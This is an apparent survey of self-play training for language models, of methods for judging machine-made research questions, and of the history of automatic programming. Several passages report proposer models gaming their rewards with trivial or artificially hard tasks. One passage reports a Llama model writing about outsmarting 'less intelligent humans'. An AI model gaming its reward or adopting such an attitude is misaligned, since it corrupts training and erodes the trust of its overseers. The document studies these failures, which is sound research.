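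The solver was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Wilf and colleagues started the loop with specifications from a set of 274 problems, which earlier researchers had translated from another verification language, and tested the solver on two other sets, MBPP and HumanEval. It solved 25.25% of MBPP problems at the first attempt. Training only on the original specifications gave 10.99%, and AlphaVerus, an earlier method that relies on worked examples in the prompt, gave 6.48%. The corresponding figures on HumanEval were 16.18%, 10.99% and 7.24%.

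The paper's headline claim of an improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from an easier setting, in which the loop starts from the specifications of the test problems, though not their solutions. In that setting, the method scored 36.78% on MBPP, against 3.83% for training without new problems. The ratio is so large partly because training without new problems did worse than AlphaVerus, which involved no training. The tests on separate problems are the better guide, and in those the MBPP score still more than doubled.

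Wilf and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. When the solver trained on everything it wrote, with no check on its solutions, success on MBPP fell from 25.25% to 11.31%, about the level of training without any new problems. Keeping the same examples in the proposer's prompt throughout lowered success to 20.28% and the share of distinct specifications from 45.3% to 29.3%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered success to 23.03%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Even with the labels, the proposer had only loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

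Alternating between proposing and training improved results. With a budget of 1,000 new specifications, a single round gave a success rate of 21.0% on the original problems, while five rounds of 200 gave 42.3%. A proposer evidently does better when it has access to information about what the solver has recently learned.

### Trivial and contrived tasks

Even with a perfect verifier, a proposer can earn its reward with tasks that teach nothing. Zhao and colleagues asked their proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, hoping that the difficulty would build up, but the new program often just called the old one and returned its result. When they took the examples mainly from recent tasks, they saw signs that the tasks were collapsing into a narrow range. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference, so they kept the simpler design.

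*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that longer runs of self-play for language models tend to plateau because the proposer learns to write tasks that are hard for artificial reasons. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

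Their system has three roles. The conjecturer, which is their name for the proposer, reads a target that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler theorem that might help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new theorem for its relevance to the target, the complexity of its conclusion and whether it has redundant assumptions. The conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers:

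reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide score

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The Guide scores relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4 and redundancy as 0 or 1. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 1 for having no redundant assumptions. The Guide score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the system rescales the rewards within each batch. The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch, or if the Guide rates its complexity at 3 or 4.

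To see what the Guide contributed, Bailey and colleagues ran the system without it. After about 4 million proof attempts, the conjecturer began producing many more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, yet the solver proved fewer of the targets than with the Guide. More than 80% of the new theorems ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. To prove such a theorem, the solver only has to find one alternative that holds. Finding it can take many attempts, which raises the conjecturer's reward, but probably teaches the solver little that helps with other theorems.

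The Guide kept the theorems short and relevant, but the measured benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% of targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The estimate varied by about 1.1 points when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, so the advantage is probably real. Showing the conjecturer the unproved targets mattered more. When they stopped showing it the targets and also removed the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

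Another version kept the conjecturer fixed, so it could not learn to exploit its reward. This version beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than the versions that trained the conjecturer on the targets, even the one without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed conjecturer wrote and ran out of useful ones to learn from.

The loop can also stall when the solver's responses lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common reinforcement learning method, it soon gave almost the same response every time. It therefore proved most theorems in all eight attempts or in none. The conjecturer earned no reward in either case, so it had little to learn from, and the final result was essentially the same as without self-play. They kept the solver's responses varied by training it only on correct proofs of problems that it solved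 in at most half of its attempts.

The complete system levelled off about 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, by the researchers' estimate. After 200 rounds it had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model proved with four attempts at each. That comparison favours the smaller model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. A more informative result is that the self-play system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in 4 million attempts, although the self-play system had twice as many attempts.

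### Tasks that take many steps

A Lean theorem or a short program contains everything the solver needs. But in a computer application, a proposer often cannot tell at the start what is possible, so it might ask the solver to forward a message that does not exist. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the proposer carry out each task before assigning it.

The proposer explores the environment and states what it intends to do. It then carries out this plan, marking useful intermediate steps, and the system saves the state of the environment at each one. When it finishes, the proposer writes the final description of the task. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only this description. If it reaches a final state that matches the proposer's, it scores 1. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the saved states it reached, so an attempt that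 reaches two of three scores 0.67.

The training method compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task, so the solver learns nothing when every attempt earns zero. A solver with a 5% success rate will fail all of eight attempts about 66% of the time. Partial credit for intermediate steps means that failed attempts can earn different rewards, which gives the solver something to learn from. By the end of training in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, about 22% of attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% without the intermediate steps.

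The proposer's reward also differs from the one in Absolute Zero. Its main part is 1 − |2r − 1|, where r is again the share of successful attempts. A task earns 0.5 if the solver completes it in two of eight attempts, the maximum of 1 if it succeeds in four, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. The proposer also receives small bonuses for marking intermediate steps and using different kinds of action. These bonuses could reward padding, since a valid task earns them even if the solver never completes it. Liu and colleagues therefore rejected tasks with duplicate steps. They also traced which of the proposer's actions contributed to the final result, and found that a larger share did so with the intermediate steps than without them.

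The experiments used AppWorld, ALFWorld, which is a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, which is a text simulation of simple science experiments. They compared Explorer-Zero with two other self-play methods. R-Zero trains its proposer but takes the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct, and Self-Challenging has a fixed proposer that writes a checking program for each task. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed by models with 4 billion parameters in the text simulations and 30 billion in AppWorld.

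| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on human-written tasks gave better results than training on tasks the system generated, though only slightly in AppWorld. Using both worked best, but those runs included 200 steps of self-play before the usual training, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

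Exploration was essential in ScienceWorld. When the proposer wrote tasks from a description of the environment, without acting in it, the solver scored 4.8%, lower than with no training. Letting the proposer act raised this to 24.7%, and adding the intermediate steps raised it to 42.9%. In AppWorld, the intermediate steps helped most on the most complex tasks and made little consistent difference on the simpler ones.

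### What "zero data" leaves for people to supply

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as using "zero data", which is true only of the practice problems in the last stage of training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) is more precise, sorting training methods by what people must keep providing while the model learns. At level L0, people judge individual answers. At L1, they build reusable evaluators, and at L2 the rewards no longer depend on human evaluation. At L3, the system also produces its own tasks and experience without continued human design. L4 is an ideal in which the model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together.

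By this description, Absolute Zero and Explorer-Zero belong at about L3. Both the Lean system and Propose, Solve, Verify come close, but people chose the problems that start or steer them. None of the four reaches L4, because their verifiers and reward rules stay fixed. Considerable human knowledge also went into all four beforehand, and Yang and colleagues stress that the levels do not measure this.

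| System | Work it removes | Starting model | Environment and verifier | Reward and instructions | Problems from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Writing practice problems and answers | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 | Python, with a list of forbidden modules | Solve-rate formula, detailed prompts for each task type | One trivial program, which is optional |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Writing further specifications and their solutions | Qwen2.5-Coder | Verus | Difficulty thresholds, prompt with labelled examples | A starting set of specifications |
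| Self-guided self-play in Lean | Writing intermediate theorems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean | Solve-rate formula, the Guide's scoring rules | 3,323 target theorems |
| Explorer-Zero | Writing tasks and success checks | Qwen3 | Simulated worlds, rules for matching states | Difficulty formula, bonuses, tools for marking steps | None for training, but people built the worlds' starting states |

The starting model is the largest of these contributions. It was trained on a great deal of human writing, including programming exercises and their solutions. The running-totals task in Absolute Zero, for instance, closely resembles a common interview question about finding part of a list with a given sum, and would not count as new by Lenat's standard.

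People also contribute their judgement while developing the system. Bailey and colleagues arrived at the Guide's scoring rules by running it for a long time, reading the theorems it produced, and telling it to give lower scores to theorems with the faults they noticed. The rules therefore reflect a human view of what makes a theorem worth proving, as did Lenat's hand-set ratings on AM's agenda. The Guide applies these rules to thousands of theorems without further help, but does not revise them. Bailey and colleagues expect harder targets to require a Guide that learns which theorems are useful.

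During Absolute Zero's training, a Llama model planned a deliberately baffling program and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Its instructions had asked for a puzzle to challenge a test subject, which may explain much of the wording. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless took the output as a sign that such training still needs human oversight, even when people don't have to write the tasks.

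## How to judge whether a machine-made problem is worth posing

It is surprisingly hard to say what would show that a machine-made problem is worth solving. Novelty is not enough, since finding the product of two random 50-digit numbers is almost certainly a problem nobody has posed before, and nobody needs the answer. In self-play, a reward based on how often the solver fails doesn't separate worthwhile tasks from pointless ones either.

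### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a formal definition of open-endedness, the property of a system that keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be papers, game strategies or problems. The observer has seen the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. Write E[ℓ(t, T)] for the observer's expected error. The system is novel if:

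for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict than the ones before it. The system is learnable if:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions. Some invented figures show the pattern:

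| Artifacts seen so far | Error on no. 7 | Error on no. 8 | Error on no. 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

A television showing random dots fails the first condition. The viewer gradually learns how often each shade appears, but next year's picture is no harder to predict than tomorrow's. If somebody keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the pictures may go on surprising the viewer, but the set fails the second condition because the earlier kinds of noise don't help to predict the next one. The random multiplication problems fail the first condition, since anyone who has seen a hundred of them knows what to expect of the rest.

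Whether a system that plays a fixed game counts as open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, produced a series of ever stronger players during its training. Human experts found their moves surprising and could improve by studying them, so Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for those experts. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in any of these players, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Go also has a finite number of positions, so the improvement cannot go on forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended for a limited period. They put that period at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants.

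The example for a research field is an imagined student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper would help the student predict the next.

Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority because the aim is to produce things of value to people. They also point out that a machine with a larger memory might still find its own output learnable after people no longer could. Once someone has chosen the observer, the definition can be tested, for instance by measuring how well people predict a system's output.

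However, the definition has no separate term for whether an artifact matters. Instead, the observer decides which features are worth predicting, and the measure of error reflects that choice. A student reading a paper, for example, pays attention to its method and ignores its font. The definition rules out noise and repetition, but Hughes and colleagues accept that an open-ended system could still end up producing obscure theorems. The definition also applies to a whole sequence of artifacts, so it cannot be used to grade a single question.

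### Four ways to score a proposed question

Researchers have mainly used four methods to grade individual questions and ideas.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Whether specialists find the idea new and promising | Slow, and specialists often disagree |
| Comparison with later papers | Whether researchers went on to pursue it | Penalises good ideas that nobody pursued |
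| Language-model judges | An estimate of expert opinion on thousands of ideas | May reward the wording of an idea |
| Carrying the idea out | Whether it works | Expensive, and a good question can have a dull answer |

The best-known expert study is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas or to review them without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. On average, the reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human experts' ideas 4.84. But only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

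In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours on one. Reviewers then scored the resulting short papers. Scores fell much further for the machine's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Both studies are now out of date as measurements of what models can do, but they are still a good reason to distrust novelty ratings for ideas that nobody has tried.

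Because testing ideas takes so many resources, some researchers have trained models to predict the results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods whose scores on public benchmarks were already known. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the better method in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Some of what makes an idea succeed must therefore be visible in its description. But success here means a higher score on an existing benchmark, so people had already chosen the problem.

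*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares papers that appeared in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals written by six language models. The models worked in four research areas from the literature as it stood in 2025. They took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

On its own, such a comparison is unfair to an original idea, which resembles nothing people have published. So the researchers also had experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones everyone had overlooked.

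### Language models as judges of novelty

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested whether a language model can replace the experts. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the final questions. Six models then read the earlier work that had influenced each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of two judges, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, that scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, how well it addressed a gap in the literature, and how non-obvious it was.

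OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest. Both judges rated its best question less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49.1% when they saw the questions side by side. Two specialists then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the authors' in 50 cases, without knowing which was which, and came to the opposite conclusion.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
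|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The comparison rule inflates the judges' figures because it sets the best of five machine questions against a single human one. If all six were equally good and their scores varied at random, a machine question would come first five times out of six. The rule doesn't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions. They said many of the machine's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow, often a small change to something in one of the background papers.

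An automatic measure of similarity did not detect this fault, and it rated the authors' questions as closer to the background papers than the models' questions were. Sinhahajari and colleagues found it with a more direct test, in which Gemini scored how tightly each question was tied to a single source, from 0 for a broad question to 3 for a narrow one. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while the six models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.55, even though each model was credited with its broadest question. A judge model can detect narrowness when its instructions mention it, but does not seem to consider it when scoring novelty.

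### Naming the result that would refute an idea

Another approach is to make the proposals themselves easier to judge. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, introduced Lit2Test, a benchmark in which every proposal must say in advance what would prove it wrong. A model reads four related papers and fills in six fields:

- a gap in the literature
- a hypothesis
- the smallest experiment that could test it
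- the measurement that would decide the matter
- a result that would support the hypothesis
- a result that would refute it

One group of papers studies language models that answer questions about long documents. One paper reports that models invent fewer facts when they first retrieve relevant passages and then reason about them, while another finds that retrieving more text is enough. The better of two proposals gave both methods the same amount of retrieved text, counted unsupported claims as that amount grew, and stated which result would refute the hypothesis.

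Wang and colleagues also used these papers to show that other scoring methods can be unstable. A judge model with no fixed format ranked GPT-5.2's idea above one from GLM-5, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. When they scored the same ideas by how closely they resembled a later paper, GLM-5's idea scored higher, but using a different later paper reversed the result.

In the full benchmark, four models wrote proposals for 200 groups of papers, which gave 1,200 pairs to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. The researchers excluded 250 pairs from the ranking because Gemini declared a tie at least once or changed its choice when the order changed. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the remaining 950, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second judge model from a different company produced the same ranking.

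All the models adequately filled in the field stating what result would refute their proposal, so it hardly separated them. It alone decided only one of the 180 judgements that scored each quality separately. The judge did check the field, since it preferred the intact proposal in all 40 comparisons where the researchers had deliberately spoiled that field in the other proposal. The models differed more in whether the experiment was small enough to run and whether the chosen measurement would settle the question.

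Being able to name a result that would refute a proposal is therefore better treated as a minimum standard than as a sign of a good question. For example, a claim about the product of two 50-digit numbers can be tested, but the question isn't worth asking. Lit2Test also stops before the experiment, so the proposals could be well designed and still produce no useful findings.

### Counting the hints a model needs

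Most tests that compare a model's ideas with later papers give the model only one or a few attempts, and almost always record a failure. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how close the model came by counting how much help it needs. As in Twenty Questions, the model generates a multiple-choice question about the hidden idea, and it assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, the guide, is given the idea and picks an answer. If the first model assigned that answer a probability of p, the answer counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so a probability of 50% counts as 1 bit and 25% as 2 bits.

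One example uses ResNet, an influential neural network design. The first question is which field the idea belongs to, and the model gives language processing a probability of 0.45, computer vision 0.30 and robotics 0.25. The guide picks computer vision, which takes 1.74 bits. After three questions and a total of 7.38 bits, the model produces the right idea.

Without the guide, the model would pick its own answers at random according to the probabilities it had stated. Its chance of giving the same three answers would be the product of their individual probabilities, which is 2^−7.38, or about 0.6%. Other routes might lead to the same idea, so the model's chance of finding it without the guide is at least this high. In general, a total of K bits means a chance of at least 2^−K. Wen and colleagues can therefore put a lower limit on chances far too small to measure by running the model repeatedly.

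The test covered five models and 87 deep-learning papers that appeared between May and September 2026. Each had been the top paper of the day on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research. Papers that any of the models could recall from the title were excluded. A separate judge model decided whether a proposal had captured the paper's central object and how it works. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits, with a median of 69.9, while the openly released GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. Choosing at random among three of the models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, because they tended to do well on different papers.

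A figure of 69.9 bits corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 10²¹. Wen and colleagues warn against reading this as hopeless, because it is the chance of producing one particular idea out of an enormous number, many of which may be just as good. The figures are more useful for comparing models and seeing where they need help. Their worked example is SkillNet, a shared library of reusable skills for AI agents, which comes from a March 2026 paper and so is not among the 87. Fable 5 needed 11.9 bits to find the right field, 32.8 to reach the idea of a skill library, and 64.1 to get the whole idea, including how the library organises the skills. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 74 of the 87 papers and needed an average of 72 bits on those, of which about 44 supplied keywords for concepts it had missed.

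The method also gives a practical form to the observer in the definition of open-endedness. In a second version of their definition, Hughes and colleagues call an artifact novel if the observer needs many bits to describe it. By this measure, a paper that a model can describe in few bits is not very novel to it. A low bit count can therefore mean that the model is good at producing ideas or that the paper was predictable. Using the same papers for every model makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that the ideas were good. That would also require measuring how many bits the model needs for ideas that failed. If it needed about as many, the model could produce good ideas but could not distinguish them from bad ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

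### Theorems that are correct but not worth proving

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a machine's claim is true, so the only question left is whether the claim is worth making. In *FORMALTCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in theoretical computer science, which covers what computers can compute and how efficiently. They used their benchmark of 143 theorems from recent conference papers as a source of examples for a system that makes its own claims.

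The system has three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A planner reads a sample of the theorems and proposes a new research objective. A formaliser translates it into Lean, with up to three rounds of error messages to help get it to compile. A judge then discards any claim it considers not new enough. The system generated 64 claims this way.

Experts next removed results that other researchers had already established, and two of them assessed each remaining claim for novelty and value. The system tried to prove only the claims that the experts had kept. Six of the 64 claims passed both expert review and the proof checker.

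The proofs were not the main obstacle. Given formal statements of the conference theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved 26.6% of them within eight attempts, and it proved a substantially higher share of the claims the experts kept. This implies that the experts kept at most 22 of the 64 claims, or about a third, even though a judge model had already screened them for novelty. Wang and colleagues think the kept claims were easier for the model to prove because they followed its own line of reasoning. They may also have been easier than theorems from leading conferences.

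The result is hard to interpret because researchers also discard most of their early ideas, and the experts did not assess human first drafts alongside the machine's. Six good claims from 64 attempts might be useful to a researcher who has time to sort through them, but they are much less useful to a system that has to work alone, because it would need to find those six without help.

### Inventing Go and asking the right question

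Some people apply a much stricter test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has often asked whether a system could invent a game as good as Go, rather than a good move within it. He has said such a game would take minutes to learn and more than a lifetime to master, could be played in an afternoon, and would be beautiful. AlphaGo had already found a good move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Few human experts would have considered that move, move 37, which helped AlphaGo win the game.

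Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, distinguishes answering questions from posing them. In *The Einstein AI model*, he calls AlphaGo's move 37 a top student's answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. Wolf had been an excellent student but found, to his shock, that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks the main AI benchmarks are the kind of exams he used to pass. He told Fortune (2025) that asking the question is the hard part of science.

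Wolf calls for tests of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints, and ask non-obvious questions that lead to new research. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it cannot have learned about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions, but he leaves the details open.

Much of Hassabis's criterion can be measured. Timing new players would show how long the rules take to learn and how long a game lasts. Depth is harder to measure, but one reasonable way is to rank players so that each beats the one below in, say, two-thirds of their games, then count the levels. A deep game has many levels, and programs of increasing strength could fill most of them. Beauty and lasting appeal depend on people, and the best evidence would be that they still play the game years later.

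Cameron Browne's program Ludi is a modest precedent. In 2007, it recombined the rules of existing board games and tested the new games by playing them against itself. One of them, Yavalath, went on sale. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. It is a neat game, though not nearly as good as Go. Browne had based Ludi's scoring on how people ranked existing games.

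Wolf's criteria would need different tests. To test whether a model can challenge accepted knowledge, researchers could give it claims that were once accepted, some of which later work overturned, and ask it to pick out the doubtful ones. They would also have to count false alarms, since a model that doubted everything would catch every error. Priced Guidance already offers a way to measure how small a hint is enough. For questions that open up new research, the natural measure is how much work other people later do on them, as mathematicians did on Graffiti's conjectures, but this takes years.

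The main practical problem is the lack of examples. Wolf estimates that real shifts in scientific thinking happen once or twice a year, so a test with 50 new shifts would take at least 25 years to assemble. Researchers could use older discoveries instead, as in the Einstein Test, which would train a model only on text from before a discovery. Otherwise they have to settle for ordinary good papers, as Wen and colleagues did. These are easier to collect but are not the kind of shift Wolf means.

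### Whether worth is only a matter of taste

A sceptic could say that all these tests are misguided because the worth of a question is a matter of taste. Evidence on individual judgements gives this view considerable support. The two experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues agreed in 60% of cases, but given how often each favoured the authors' questions overall, they would have agreed in about 49% by chance. In Lit2Test, three computer science undergraduates chose between proposals, and their agreement was 0.238 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

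To study why experts disagree, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. The researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals agreed only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the preferences they now held with strong confidence. Some of the disagreements had been about whether a technique would work. Others came from misreading the proposal, so they were not matters of taste and careful reading could remove them.

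For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. That figure is high partly because they selected the clearest cases, so we can infer little from it about proposals of similar quality. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

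Groups of judgements are also more reliable than single ones. Both of Sinhahajari's experts preferred the human questions overall, though they often disagreed on particular cases. In Lit2Test, a majority of the undergraduates chose a clear winner in 39 of the pairs on which the judge model had been consistent. Their choice matched the model's in 34 of those. So the sceptic is largely right about a single question, especially when the alternatives are close, but much less right about a system that has posed hundreds.

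Carrying out an idea can also settle some disagreements about its worth. Reviewers in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's studies changed their assessments after the ideas had been carried out, so their first opinions were partly predictions, which can be wrong. A fair test of machine-made problems would therefore use many questions and several experts, let the experts discuss their differences, and report how often they agree. A score such as Fable 5's 60% is hard to interpret without that agreement rate, because it would be poor if experts agreed on everything but respectable if they agreed only 65% of the time.

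## Seventy years of claims about automatic programming

Writing programs seems easier to automate than choosing good questions, because a computer can test the result. People have claimed since at least the early 1950s that machines can write programs. These claims were often true at the time, but the meaning of "automatic programming" kept changing. According to course notes from UT Austin, "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice". A useful way to compare the systems is by what a person still had to write.

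### From punched tape to FORTRAN

Early programmers punched their instructions into paper tape as patterns of holes. Saul Gorn, who worked at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, concluded in an early paper that automatic programming was feasible. He meant what programmers now call an assembler. A person would write a short code such as CLA for each instruction, and the computer would punch the right holes. This saved tedious work, but the person still had to write every instruction. The software engineer David Parnas later dated Gorn's paper to the 1940s, while Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, placed the first assemblers in the 1950s.

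The mathematician Grace Hopper wanted the computer to do more of the programming. Her paper *The Education of a Computer* (1952) described a "compiling routine" for UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, that would assemble a program from ready-made pieces. Her example was the formula y = e^(−x²) sin cx. The mathematician first broke it into five steps: square x, raise e to minus that power, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the two results. The mathematician then numbered the quantities and looked up a code for each operation in a catalogue, such as "amc" for multiplying by a constant. A few more lines specified how to step through the values of x, when to print and when to stop. The compiling routine found the piece of program for each code, adjusted its addresses and joined the pieces.

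Three years later, one of Hopper's compilers could produce a finished program in as little as three minutes. But Hopper (1955) warned in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* that such routines "cannot define a problem nor adapt it to a computer". She estimated that defining the problem, analysing it and planning the program took 85% of the preparation time, while coding and debugging took 15%. Her compilers mainly reduced the time spent on coding and debugging. She said that walking up to a computer and saying "write my payroll checks" was still science fiction.

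John Backus and his colleagues at IBM developed FORTRAN between 1954 and 1957. It let people write formulas and loops in a notation close to algebra, and Backus (1958) presented it under the title *Automatic Programming*. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) covers more than a dozen earlier or contemporary efforts, beginning with Konrad Zuse's Plankalkül of 1945.

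The FORTRAN team thought that making the general plan was often a small job compared with devising and coding the machine procedures. Hopper's figures seem to contradict this because she counted detailed flow charts for a particular machine as planning. FORTRAN removed much of the need for those charts too, but its users still had to choose a method and write it out step by step.

### Specifications in logic and in plain descriptions

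From the late 1960s, some researchers tried to let people specify what a program should do, but not how. Cordell Green, and later Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, started from a specification in formal logic of how the output must relate to the input. A theorem prover then tried to prove that a suitable output existed for every input. If the proof showed how to construct that output, its steps could serve as a program.

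This approach is elegant, but it never became a common way to write software. UT Austin's notes on a 1988 article by Charles Rich and Richard Waters give two reasons. The number of possible proof steps grows so quickly that the method works only for small problems, and people find it hard to write specifications in logic.

Robert Balzer's group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute therefore wanted to start from something less formal. In *A Global View of Automatic Programming* (1973), Balzer proposed that users describe a problem entirely in the terms of their own field. But such descriptions have gaps. Balzer, Goldman and Wile pointed out in *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding* that people always build a formal specification from an informal one, which leaves out whatever its writer expects a reader to infer. The group built a prototype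 that used context to fill these gaps and tried it on a few examples.

By the 1980s, automatic programming had become broader in scope and less automatic. Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, held that it must include obtaining the specification, checking that it matches what the user intended, and translating it interactively into a form that a compiler can handle. Feather, a colleague at Balzer's institute, described this translation as proceeding "with human assistance". People no longer had to write the whole program, but they had to supply the specification, check the machine's interpretation and help choose how to implement it.

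### Sorting a list in four ways

Sorting a short list, say 7, 3, 5, shows which decisions moved from person to machine.

Take an imaginary early computer whose instructions are four-digit numbers. The first digit is the operation: 1 fetches the number in a memory cell, 2 subtracts the number in a cell, 3 jumps to another instruction if the result is negative, and 4 stores the result in a cell. The other digits give the cell or, for a jump, the instruction to go to. If the list begins in cell 100, these nine instructions put its first two numbers in order:

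```
1100  2101  3010  1100  4200  1101  4100  1200  4101
```

The first three instructions subtract 3 from 7 and would jump to instruction 10 if the answer were negative, because the numbers would then already be in order. The answer is 4, so the other six instructions swap the numbers, using cell 200 for temporary storage. The programmer needs further instructions to move on to the next pair and to repeat the process. On many early machines, the program did this by changing the cell numbers inside its own instructions.

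In FORTRAN, the main part of a complete sort takes eight lines:

```
      M = N - 1
      DO 20 I = 1, M
      DO 20 J = 1, M
      IF (A(J) - A(J+1)) 20, 20, 10
   10 TEMP = A(J)
      A(J) = A(J+1)
      A(J+1) = TEMP
   20 CONTINUE
```

N is the length of the list and A(J) is its Jth number. The program goes through the list N − 1 times, swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order. The compiler assigns the memory cells and works out the addresses, but the programmer has to choose the method. This one is slow, since it makes almost a million comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers.

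A logical specification does not mention a method:

for every list x there is a list y such that y is a rearrangement of x, and yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair in y

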